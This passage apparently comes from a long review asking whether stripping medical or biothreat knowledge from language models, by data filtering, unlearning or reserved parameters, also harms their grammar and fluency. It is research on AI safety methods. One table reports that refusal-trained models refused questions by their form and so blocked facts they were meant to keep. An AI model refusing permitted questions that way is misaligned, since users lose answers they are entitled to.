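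The damage is this small only when the filter is moderate. Rathi and Radford also trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of all tokens removed. When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology. The most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. Rathi and Radford think such filters harm larger models less, because larger models need fewer examples to learn what the developer wants to keep.

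### Repetition in answers about medicine

The models' answers to medical questions are the evidence most relevant to the linguistic argument. The judge model's instructions defined a coherent answer as one in "fluent English", even if it made no logical sense, so the coherence score measures fluency.

Token filtering made the models' answers four times less coherent and relevant and ten times less correct, according to the paper's text. A figure caption instead gives three times for coherence and relevance and up to twenty times for correctness. The "up to" may refer to the worse of the two token-filtering methods, but that doesn't explain the caption's lower figure for coherence. By either set of figures, the models lost much of their ability to write normal-sounding English about medicine. Document filtering had a milder effect.

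Rathi and Radford print answers to five randomly chosen questions. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with loss masking wrote twice that "the most common cause of lung cancer is lung cancer". When asked how adults get botulism, it attributed the disease to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with token replacement answered the botulism question with a long chain of cell divisions, each "followed by a cell division".

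Most of these sentences are grammatical, with verbs that agree with their subjects and well-formed relative clauses. One answer contains the odd phrase "a lung cancer", but the unfiltered model wrote that too. The filtered model mainly fails by repeating a sentence instead of moving on to a new one, which is still a loss of general language competence.

The filtered models also appear to have lost an everyday meaning of *cold*, the illness, which English speakers know without studying medicine. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described a sore throat and a runny nose. All three filtered models wrote about temperature instead, and one described a cold as "a lack of heat". One question can't show how common such losses are, but encyclopaedic semantics would predict them, because on that view removing the facts about colds also removes one meaning of the word.

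The repetition has at least two possible causes. Token filtering hides ordinary words in medical passages, so the models may never have learned how sentences about medicine usually continue. Or they may lack knowledge of the topic, and a small model without that knowledge may repeat the few relevant words it has. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, can keep talking by using general words such as *thing* and *place*. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking the unfiltered model about an invented disease or sport. If it also repeated itself, ignorance alone would be enough to cause the problem, without a separate loss of language ability.

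### Cost by distance from medicine

The experiments in *DETER*, by Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, allow a closer comparison of near and distant subjects. They trained models of four sizes on FineWeb-Edu and removed the most medical documents until 20% of the tokens were gone. They then compared four ways of removing medicine:

- document filtering alone;
- token filtering with replacement;
- document filtering followed by RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget domain;
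- document filtering with suppression, their own method, which takes one step of gradient ascent on medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps.

The table shows the results for their largest models, with 1.03 billion parameters. Every figure is the change in loss compared with a model trained on unfiltered text, so a positive number means a worse model. The first column covers ordinary web text, and the others cover the words of the correct answer to exam questions.

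| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

With every method, the damage falls steeply with distance from medicine. After document filtering, the model gives each token of a correct medical answer about 28% of its former probability, on average. The figure is 64% for biology and 97% for other subjects. Within biology, suppression raised the loss more on research in fields close to medicine, such as immunology and neuroscience, than on research in other fields. This held at every model size.

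Document filtering raises biology loss partly because the filter is imprecise. Glarou and Jaggi set it to catch 99% of medical documents, and at that setting more than half of the documents it removes aren't medical. Many of them are presumably about biology. A better classifier might therefore reduce this increase, but a larger model apparently would not. The increase was 0.49 in the smallest model and 0.44 in the largest, with no steady trend between them.

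The token filter in the table removed far more medicine than the document filter, but it did slightly less damage to biology per unit of medical loss (0.33 against 0.35). This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering is more precise than document filtering, which the table seems at first to contradict. The token filter was also harsh, hiding 20% of all tokens, more than twice the 9.2% at which the classifier best balanced missed medical words against false alarms.

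The two studies also use measures of different sensitivity. Rathi and Radford call the damage to biology slight because exam scores barely fell. The probability of a correct biology answer can fall by a third without changing the score, as long as it stays higher than the probabilities of the wrong answers.

### How general loss can fall

The −0.02 in the table probably reflects extra training on the kind of text used in the test, rather than an improvement in the model's English from removing medicine. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the unfiltered model used about a fifth of them on text that the filter would have removed. The filtered model used all of its steps on text that passed the filter, so it trained on 25% more of that text. The test for general loss used only documents that would have passed the filter.

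This comparison also accounts for the possibility that a filtered model might do worse just because it has less to read. If Glarou and Jaggi had replaced random documents with others from the same collection, they would have had another ordinary sample of FineWeb-Edu, so the unfiltered model is already a fair random control for document filtering. Compared with this control, the results indicate that a page of medical text helps a model predict other text slightly less than an average page from the rest of the corpus does.

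A model could still learn some general English from medical pages. To find out how much, an experimenter could train the filtered model for only 80% of the steps, so that it processed the same amount of non-medical text as the unfiltered one. If it then did worse on general text, the medical pages must have contributed something.

Token filtering also reduces the amount of training, because no other text replaces the hidden tokens. A model with 20% of its tokens hidden learns from 20% fewer predictions in the same number of steps. Some of the +0.06 on general text may come from this reduction, some from the broken contexts, and some from stray medical words in the test documents. A control model trained with random phrases hidden would separate the effect of less training from the effect of removing the subject, but neither study includes one.

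### When a good average hides a broken subject

Glarou and Jaggi also measured loss on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers. After document filtering, the largest model's loss rose by only 0.21, although it had seen almost no documents about medicine. Most of the words in a medical paper are ordinary English or general scientific prose, which the model could learn from texts on physics or chemistry. This is good evidence that a model can learn much of the medical register from documents on other subjects.

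Suppression raised the loss on PubMed by 8.04 but the loss on general text by only 0.01. The PubMed figure is an average over all tokens, so the model probably fails to predict many ordinary words in medical papers as well as the technical ones. Gradient ascent alone ruins a finished model, but here the 50 ordinary training steps between suppression steps seem to repair the damage everywhere except near the target.

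Even this protection depends on how the training program handles its running averages of recent changes, which it uses to set the size and direction of the next change. In a test with a 113-million-parameter model, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share these averages. Loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when each process kept its own. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5, so the model with shared averages did far worse on biology than random guessing. Yet the two models had almost the same general loss. A normal average loss on general text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can still write a sentence about a neighbouring subject.

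### Larger models and hazardous subjects

*Deep Ignorance* tests filtering at a larger scale and on a subject closer to the real concern, biological threats. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They measured knowledge related to these threats with harmless questions on similar topics.

The strictest filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "viral assembly" and "phage library", and removes any document containing at least two of them. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In a milder version, a classifier checks the documents the list catches and puts the harmless ones back. This reduced the share removed in the final stage to 4.96%. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that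 every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

The table shows the scores for each combination of filters. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Main stage / final stage | Biothreat questions | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
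| No filter / no filter | 43.0% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| List / list | 35.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| List / list and classifier | 34.0% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| List and classifier / list and classifier | 35.3% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| List and classifier / list | 36.8% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% |

Filtering lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points and did no clear harm on the other tests. LAMBADA is the most relevant of these to coherence, because it asks for the last word of a passage, which can only be guessed from the whole passage. No filtered model did worse on it than the unfiltered one, but two did better by 5 and 7 points, and there is no obvious reason why removing virology text should improve this kind of prediction. If scores can move that much for unknown reasons, the test can't rule out a small loss. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues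 warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They replaced the removed examples with others from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number. With their chosen filter, they found no significant drop in performance on prose, computer code, mathematics, MMLU or harmless questions about chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results were noisy. Stricter filters mainly hurt performance on chemistry and biology.

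The prose result is the most useful evidence on language competence because it measures how well the model predicts ordinary writing. However, the filter removed only part of the hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing gives 25%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. With so little knowledge removed, we should expect little damage.

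Companies already filter the training data for some of the models they release, but they publish few details. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's documentation for a downloadable model says the company filtered out harmful data, especially hazardous biology knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI removed and have no unfiltered version of the model for comparison, so they can't measure the effect on its other abilities. Anthropic cautions that some abilities with both harmless and dangerous uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or any other method to separate cleanly.

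### How much the remaining text can teach

Filtering out a domain may do little harm because models learn a good deal about a missing skill from the rest of their training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this with small models that learned chess from records of games. One experiment applied loss masking to a rule of chess instead of a subject. The model read whole games, but the training program ignored its predictions whenever a king was in check.

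The model never properly learned the rule. In check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the threat, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But it was still good at picking the best legal reply. When there were at least two, the one it rated most likely matched the player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for chance. Its general ability to choose good moves carried over from the rest of the game. By analogy, a model trained without medical text should handle ordinary sentences about medicine quite well but have trouble with conventions found only in medical text, such as *status post*.

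Marosi and Antal also give a formula for what happens when some examples remain. If *f* is the share of a skill's examples that the model still learns from, then

odds(*f*) = *f* · odds(1) + (1 − *f*) · odds(0)

Here odds(1) are the odds that a fully trained model answers correctly, and odds(0) are the odds for a model trained on none of the examples. The formula compares models that are equally good at everything else.

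The graded prediction, that a model gets worse at each grammatical pattern in proportion to the evidence lost, can be illustrated with rough numbers. Suppose a fully trained model gives the right form odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and an untrained one gives it even odds, or 50%. If a common pattern loses 20% of its examples, the odds fall to 7.4 to 1, which is still 88%. If a pattern loses 90% of its examples, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, or 64%. Losing a fifth of the evidence for verb agreement would therefore hardly matter, but a model trained without medical writing would be much worse at a pattern found mostly there.

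The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has tried the formula on the grammar of medical text. It fitted the chess rule and the capitals of countries well, but Marosi and Antal had to adjust it for several other skills. They also found that the gap between partly and fully trained models widens as models get better at everything else. Similarly, in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments on grammar, a larger corpus didn't close the gap left by missing examples. Better models may therefore be further behind on the few patterns that a filter removes almost completely, even if they lose little elsewhere.

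### Against the three predictions

The results count against the strong prediction that grammar gets worse everywhere. Widespread damage should have raised the loss on general web text in *DETER* and on prose in Anthropic's experiment, and made Rathi and Radford's models less fluent when they followed everyday instructions. Any such effects were tiny or absent.

The graded prediction fits the overall pattern. It allows for a slight gain on distant text, and loss on general text did fall slightly in *DETER*. It also implies that damage should be concentrated near the removed domain. But the biology results come from exam questions, so they show a loss of knowledge, and an imprecise filter would produce them even if grammar were independent of subject matter. The repetitive answers about medicine are better evidence of a loss of language, although missing knowledge might explain those too.

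These studies also don't rule out the null prediction, that grammar stays intact, mainly because none of them reports a grammar test like BLiMP. Average loss is a poor substitute because worse grammar would raise it only slightly, and the extra training on non-medical text could easily hide that rise.

The choice of training text also makes harm to grammar less likely. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, which probably include very few clinical notes, so the filter had little text in the clipped style of "Patient denies chest pain" to remove. Much other scientific prose remained. Filtering out most of the scientific writing or conversation in a model's training text would be a harder test, as would filtering out a domain with a more unusual style than medicine, such as law.

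The results also don't show what happens in the most capable models. The largest model here has 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues didn't train it to compete with the best models of its size. But the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public and were trained on the same number of tokens, so researchers could compare their grammar by running BLiMP on them, with no new training. The standard sentence pairs would test everyday grammar, and a new set built from the patterns of biological and medical writing would test the grammar most at risk.

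## Can knowledge and grammar be kept in separate parts of a model?

Ordinary language models don't keep knowledge and grammar in clearly separate places, although they seem to handle the two by partly different means. Developers can build a model that stores facts from one source in parameters they can switch off. This protects grammar that many sources share, but it doesn't separate a whole subject from the language typical of it.

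### Circuits in ordinary models

The transformers behind current language models have many layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each word. A circuit is the smallest set of connections between these components that a model needs for a particular task.

To find the circuit for verb agreement, researchers give a model "The keys on the cabinet" and measure how much more probability it gives to plural verbs than to singular ones. They then give it "The key on the cabinet" and save the numbers that its components produce. Finally, they go back to the original sentence but feed the saved numbers into every connection outside the proposed circuit. If the model still prefers *are*, the circuit contains most of what the model needs. The measure of success is called faithfulness:

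F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the model's normal score, m_∅ is its score when every connection carries numbers from the altered sentence, and m_C is its score when only the circuit's connections carry numbers from the original sentence. If m = 0.8, m_∅ = −0.8 and m_C = 0.56, faithfulness is 0.85.

Hanna and colleagues searched five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Five of the tasks tested formal competence: verb agreement, choosing *she* for a heroine, the use of words like *ever*, plurals of invented nouns, and categories, as in "Roses are a type of flower". The functional tasks included naming capitals, choosing a year later than 1842, and remembering which object is in which box. The circuits were small, and the one for verb agreement used 0.71% of a model's connections on average.

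They compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either, the same measure Dunn used for grammars. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. The table gives the medians.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
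| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The formal circuits don't overlap heavily, which is evidence against a single region for grammar. But a formal circuit does better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. They give this result some weight because this measure, cross-task faithfulness, accounts for how much each shared connection matters.

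This supports the view that a model uses largely different connections to make verbs agree and to name capitals, so a precise enough change to one ability could spare the other. It doesn't support the idea that grammar is stored in one place that a developer could leave untouched, because even the circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another. Every circuit also included all of the model's MLPs, which many researchers think store facts. Changing an MLP to remove a fact therefore alters a component that every grammatical task uses, though perhaps not the neurons those tasks use, since circuits made of individual neurons overlapped very little.

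The rose task comes closest to the question of whether "insulin is a hormone" belongs to language or to medicine. Hanna and colleagues count it as formal because it concerns word meaning. Its circuit grouped with the tasks about keeping track of objects and people when measured by overlap, but with the grammar tasks when measured by cross-task faithfulness. These results don't settle where word meaning belongs, and linguists haven't settled it either.

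### Switching off the language units

Other researchers look for a language region in models the way neuroscientists look for the brain's language network. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly each unit in 18 models responds to sentences and to lists of nonsense words, then picked the units in each model with the largest difference. Disabling these units harmed performance on language tests more than disabling the same number of other units. In an article from his university, EPFL, AlKhamissi compares this to a stroke that severely impairs language but leaves other abilities intact.

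Hanna and colleagues object that the loss of language could be part of a general breakdown. A few neurons in any large model produce values up to 20 times larger than their neighbours do, so a search for large differences in activity is likely to pick them. Models depend so heavily on these neurons that rounding their values can ruin performance. Setting them to zero also gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

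The same search finds units that respond to hard reasoning or to other people's thoughts. On their project page, AlKhamissi and colleagues report that disabling the reasoning units impaired performance in mathematics in some models but not others. Disabling the units for other people's thoughts likewise impaired performance on a test of social reasoning in only some models.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports finding 5,228 neurons tied to grammatical categories such as noun and verb, about 1.1% of those examined, spread across all 32 layers. Disabling these neurons changed the category of the model's next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled. This difference makes a general breakdown a less likely explanation. But a new category isn't necessarily a mistake, because both *patient* and *sick* can follow "the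 nurse helped the".

Languages also seem to be partly separable within a model. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), disabling a core set of parameters disrupted every language, while disabling the parameters most important to English, Chinese or French had smaller and more selective effects. But how separate the languages look depends on how researchers decide which parts are important. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models and found that disabling the "Chinese" neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all of them, while disabling the "English" neurons had no clearly selective effect in 12. When the neurons were chosen using a different measure of importance, the contrast between the two languages reversed.

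Which layers are damaged may also matter. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on picture-naming models in which damage to early layers stopped them from answering, damage to middle layers made them choose words with the wrong meaning, and damage to late layers made them invent words. This suggests some division between meaning and form, but naming a picture takes only one word, so the experiment didn't test grammar.

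### Why one neuron does many jobs

Models have far more features to represent than they have neurons. A feature is anything the model keeps track of, such as "this is about insulin" or "the subject is plural". In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used very small networks to show how a model can represent more features than it has neurons. The model represents each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and these patterns overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when most features are absent most of the time, because the overlapping patterns then rarely interfere with each other.

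Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. It could represent "insulin" as (1, 0), "plural subject" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "question" as (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers can detect a feature by how closely the activity matches its pattern. If a developer switches off the first neuron, the insulin feature disappears. But the plural pattern also changes to (0, 0.87), and its match with the original falls from 1 to about 0.75, so removing insulin weakens the plural signal by a quarter.

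With thousands of neurons, the overlap between any two patterns can be tiny, so removing one fact should do almost no harm. Removing a whole subject can do more harm because a subject has many features. If patterns pointed in random directions, removing *k* independent ones from a layer with *d* dimensions would weaken an unrelated feature by *k*/*d* on average. Rathi and Radford found about 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, whose layers have 3,584 dimensions. Removing 600 independent directions would weaken an unrelated feature by about 17% on average.

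That figure is only an illustration. Trained patterns aren't random, and in Elhage's small networks, features that often occurred together tended to get patterns with little overlap. Plural subjects occur very often in medical sentences, so training should favor keeping the patterns for plural subjects and medicine apart. Models also have considerable redundancy, which *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* gives as a reason damage often has less effect than expected. Still, superposition explains how removing medicine could weaken grammar even if the model had learned none of its grammar from medical text.

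One way to limit the spillover is to suppress neurons only when the text involves the domain being removed. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and adds small gating networks. At each token, a gate multiplies selected neurons by a number between 0 (off) and 1 (unchanged). In tests with invented authors, these multipliers averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on text the model should forget and 0.79 to 0.85 on text it should keep.

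A gate can only do this if it responds differently to the two kinds of text. Prenkaj and colleagues show that a gate with the same value for both would settle at 1 − 1/(2λ), where λ is the weight on keeping the retain text intact. At their setting of λ = 1, the gate would be half open. Gating protects grammar in a sentence about football, but in a sentence about insulin, the closed gates may also suppress grammatical features that share the gated neurons.

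### Do facts depend on their wording?

If a model stored a fact separately from how it is expressed, unlearning the fact in one form should remove it in every form. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* reports a test of this with facts about 200 famous people. For example, a model might unlearn the answer to "When was Stephen King born?" and then be tested on the same fact with a fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice question. In another version, the model had to spell out the answer character by character, which forces it to use different tokens.

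The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama3-8B. The refusal training used questions about the person, while gradient ascent used ordinary text.

| Form of the test | Refusal training: facts to forget | Refusal training: facts to keep | Gradient ascent: facts to forget | Gradient ascent: facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58% | 48% | 42% | 8% |
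| Fill in the blank | 34% | 29% | 49% | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Answer spelled out | 19% | 14% | 15% | 4% |

Refusal training worked best on direct questions, the form used in training, and hardly at all on multiple choice. It also damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep nearly as much as those it was supposed to forget. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions of a certain form more than questions about a certain person. Gradient ascent was more selective, but it also had less effect when the answer used tokens it hadn't suppressed. For example, a model can still choose option "A" when it stands for 1947, even after training has made the token "1947" unlikely.

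Such figures are easy to misread. After Mistral-7B underwent unlearning with NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, the probability it gave to a correct spelled-out answer fell by 80% for the facts to forget and by 72% for the facts to keep. The 80% drop therefore mostly reflects damage to the model's ability to spell out answers, which is a language skill, rather than successful forgetting.

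Ye, Zhang and Wu, who ran these tests, propose changing the concept instead of the text. Their method alters one MLP layer so that the pattern of activity produced by the name "Stephen King" leads to the representation of another person, such as Donald Trump, while the layer's output on a large sample of Wikipedia text stays nearly the same. In Llama3-8B, the probability of correct answers to direct questions fell by 71% for the facts to forget and by only 3% for the facts to keep. The model stayed fluent because it could answer as though asked about Trump. On multiple-choice questions, however, correct answers about the facts to forget fell by only 25%.

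So a fact about a named person can be at least partly separated from the sentences that express it. Medicine has no comparable single target, because it includes thousands of concepts and many sentences about it, such as "she couldn't keep anything down", contain no medical term to redirect.

### Forgetting in one language

Changing the language is a stronger test than rephrasing, because it can change nearly every word and much of the grammar. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models new facts in one language, had them unlearn the facts in the same language, and tested them in 174 combinations of language and script. They measured what remained as

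R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

where p is the probability of the correct answer in the unlearned model (U), in a model that never learned the facts (O), and in the model before unlearning (FT). If R is 0, unlearning matched never having learned, and if it is 1, unlearning had no effect.

RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representations, removed the facts completely in the language used for unlearning. Removal was 91% when only the question was in another language, and 64% when both question and answer were. Only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal. But the facts had spread unevenly across languages before unlearning. Learning them raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the original language, 0.47 when only the question changed language, and 0.09 when the answer did too. Much of what the models learned was evidently how to produce particular words.

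In one example, a model unlearned the genre of an invented author's books from questions in Hindi written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to one of these questions fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Skow and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses "syntactic routes rather than semantic pathways". But the two questions have the same words in the same order, so their syntax is identical. The example shows that forgetting can depend on the tokens.

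Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about syntax in *Multilingual Amnesia*. They made an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn two invented authors in each of ten languages. Forgetting mostly stayed within one language, but where it spread, it spread further between languages with similar syntax. Its correlation with syntactic distance was between 0.35 and 0.40, depending on the method, compared with at most 0.17 for differences in sound patterns. Syntactic distance therefore accounts for only about 12% to 16% of the variation, and languages with similar syntax often also share vocabulary and history.

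The results for stereotypes differed from those for facts about authors. Training the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions based on national stereotypes reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This could mean that a model represents stereotypes more independently of language than recently learned facts, or that the model had learned to prefer the option "Unknown", which was available in every language.

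Removing only two authors also made general text harder to predict. Unlearning in English raised perplexity by an average of 0.55 across the ten languages, with the largest rise in Indonesian, and unlearning in Farsi raised it by 1.44. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language, the obvious remedy for incomplete forgetting, did more damage to retained facts and to the models' writing. Covering every phrasing of a subject would probably involve a similar trade-off, since each added phrasing contains more ordinary language to suppress.

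### Reserving parameters for biology

All these methods try to separate out knowledge after training has mixed it into the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead use Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves part of the model for the forget domain from the start. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and, in each layer, reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

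During training, the whole model processes articles labelled as biology, but only the reserved parameters change. For a tenth of the other articles, the training program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The model trains normally on the remaining articles. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The table compares the result with two kinds of data filtering. Each figure shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is therefore desirable for biology, the domain being removed, but undesirable for the other subjects.

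| Method | General subjects | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out biology articles | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Leaving out biology and adjacent articles | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |

Filtering improves performance on general subjects because the model gets extra training on them, as in *DETER*. SGTM carries a penalty of about 5% on those subjects. In the adjacent domain, SGTM did far more damage than leaving out biology articles alone, but far less than leaving out the adjacent articles too. It also removed the most biology knowledge. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million after RMU.

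SGTM can remove biology knowledge even when some of the biology text was unlabelled, because unlabelled text about a subject tends to change the parameters that already specialise in it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to be removed. When 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled, the parameters left after removal had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens.

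In that experiment, the reserved parameters took in Spanish grammar along with Spanish words, because both came from the same text. SGTM separates text by subject or language, according to the labels, and cannot send facts to one set of parameters and grammar to another. English grammar survives the removal of biology because the rest of the model learns it from articles on history and geography. A grammatical pattern found only in biology articles would go into the reserved parameters with the facts.

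Confining biology to a few parameters also made the model worse at learning it. The penalty on biology was already 85% before the developers switched any parameters off. The model learned biology much better when they let biology articles also change some of the shared parameters, and it still lost most of that knowledge when they switched off the biology parameters. Knowing biology well seems to depend partly on parameters that other subjects use.

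After biology was removed, the model's loss on biology articles rose moderately across many tokens rather than sharply on a few. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model really lost its knowledge of biology. It could also mean that the model got worse at predicting ordinary words in those articles. Comparing the increase on technical terms with the increase on words like *of* and *were* would show how much of the rise came from weaker general language ability.

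### Neurons for six million articles

SGTM requires developers to choose in advance which subject to remove. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model, which they call a NULL, from which a developer can remove any one of about six million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer has 500 backbone neurons, which are active for every article, and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. Each article's title determines a random selection of 100 sinks, and only those sinks are active when the model trains on that article. To remove the article, the developer stops the model from using that set of sinks.

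No one specifies which facts the sinks should store. If only one article mentions that a certain village has a clock museum, each round of training on that article changes both the backbone and the article's sinks in ways that help predict the fact. But training on other articles also changes the backbone, which tends to undo its progress. Each sink is active for only 100/8,000 of the articles, or 1.25%, so it gets much less interference and learns the fact first. Once the sinks predict the fact well, the error is small, so further training does little to store the fact in the backbone. The backbone can still learn facts that appear in many articles, because it is trained on them repeatedly.

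Ghosal and colleagues tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and measured its knowledge by the truth ratio:

TR = P(a | q)^(1/|a|) ÷ average of P(w | q)^(1/|w|)

Here *a* is the correct answer to question *q*, each *w* is one of several plausible wrong answers, and |*a*| and |*w*| are their lengths in tokens. Taking the root stops long answers from scoring low just for their length. If a two-token correct answer has a probability of 0.09, its adjusted probability is 0.3. If the adjusted probabilities of the wrong answers average 0.1, the truth ratio is 3. A model counts as knowing the fact if the ratio is above 1.

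Switching off an article's sinks and activating those of the most similar article brought the truth ratio close to zero for most facts found only in the first article. The ratio hardly changed for facts that several articles shared. Some facts found in only one article also survived, but a model trained without that article could predict those too, presumably by inferring them from related text. On the whole, switching off the sinks gave nearly the same result as retraining without the article.

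Gradient ascent and NPO failed the same test because they removed facts from related articles at about the same rate as facts found only in the target article. Neither method includes retain text in its basic form. Adding some might have helped, although Jeung and colleagues found the same problem even with retain text.

Dividing the model into a backbone and sinks did not visibly hurt its performance. It averaged 0.560 on four tests of science questions and common sense, compared with 0.555 for a standard model of the same size. The difference is well within the margin of error, but none of the tests measures grammar.

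A second experiment removed a larger source. The researchers sorted a collection of web pages into 5,000 topics, added the Harry Potter novels as another topic, and gave each topic its own sinks. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model predicted the text of the novels about as well as a model that had never seen them. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued in fluent English about a city council meeting. With the sinks on, it mentioned Hogwarts but also produced the phrase "before I go weight-out". One sample proves little, but nothing here suggests that the model needed the novels to write English.

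### Where medical language would go

The success of NULLs depends on what other sources contain. They store what is particular to one source in the sinks and what is common to many in the backbone, whether it is a fact or a piece of grammar. An unusual fact goes into the sinks because no other source in the training text repeats it, and verb agreement goes into the backbone because every source uses it.

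Many facts and phrases recur across medical articles but are rare elsewhere. If every article is its own source, the phrase *status post* and the fact that insulin lowers blood sugar should both end up in the backbone, since many medical articles contain them. Switching off the sinks of every medical article would then leave much of the subject in place. If all medical text is a single source, both the fact and the phrase should go into its sinks, and switching off those sinks would remove both. Choosing larger or smaller sources changes how much the developer removes, but it doesn't separate the subject's facts from its language.

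This suggests that a model can lose an entire source and keep the patterns it learned jointly from that source and others, such as the grammar that medicine shares with other subjects. Unlearning can't guarantee that. For patterns typical of medicine, the graded prediction still applies.

The model with 5,000 topics could provide a direct test, since some of the topics are presumably medical. An experimenter could switch off the sinks for the medical topics, then switch off those for the same number of random topics instead, and compare the model's grammar on everyday and clinical sentences in the two cases. The experimenter would have to account for the model falling back on the nearest topic's sinks, because a neighbouring topic such as nutrition could supply some of the missing language.

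## Is selective ignorance coherent?

Selective ignorance means lacking one knowledge domain while keeping all other knowledge and abilities. It is a sensible goal only if its description is consistent, the ignorance lasts once the model starts to read and reason, and an ignorant model is worth having. The ordinary ignorance of someone who never studied medicine mostly meets these conditions, but total ignorance of medicine has problems with all three.

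### Mrs T and McKinley

The philosopher Stephen Stich describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book on the everyday notion of belief. President William McKinley's assassination in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still liked to explain how it affected politics. Then her memory began to fail. She forgot how the Senate differs from the House, then what a president does, and eventually what death is. In a conversation that Stich reconstructs from the last weeks of her life, she could still say "McKinley was assassinated," but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, or whether people who are assassinated die.

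Nearly everyone Stich asked thought that Mrs T no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. He concludes that whether someone has a belief depends partly on their other beliefs. Mrs T's English was fine, as it often is in people with semantic dementia, but her sentence "McKinley was assassinated" no longer expressed any knowledge.

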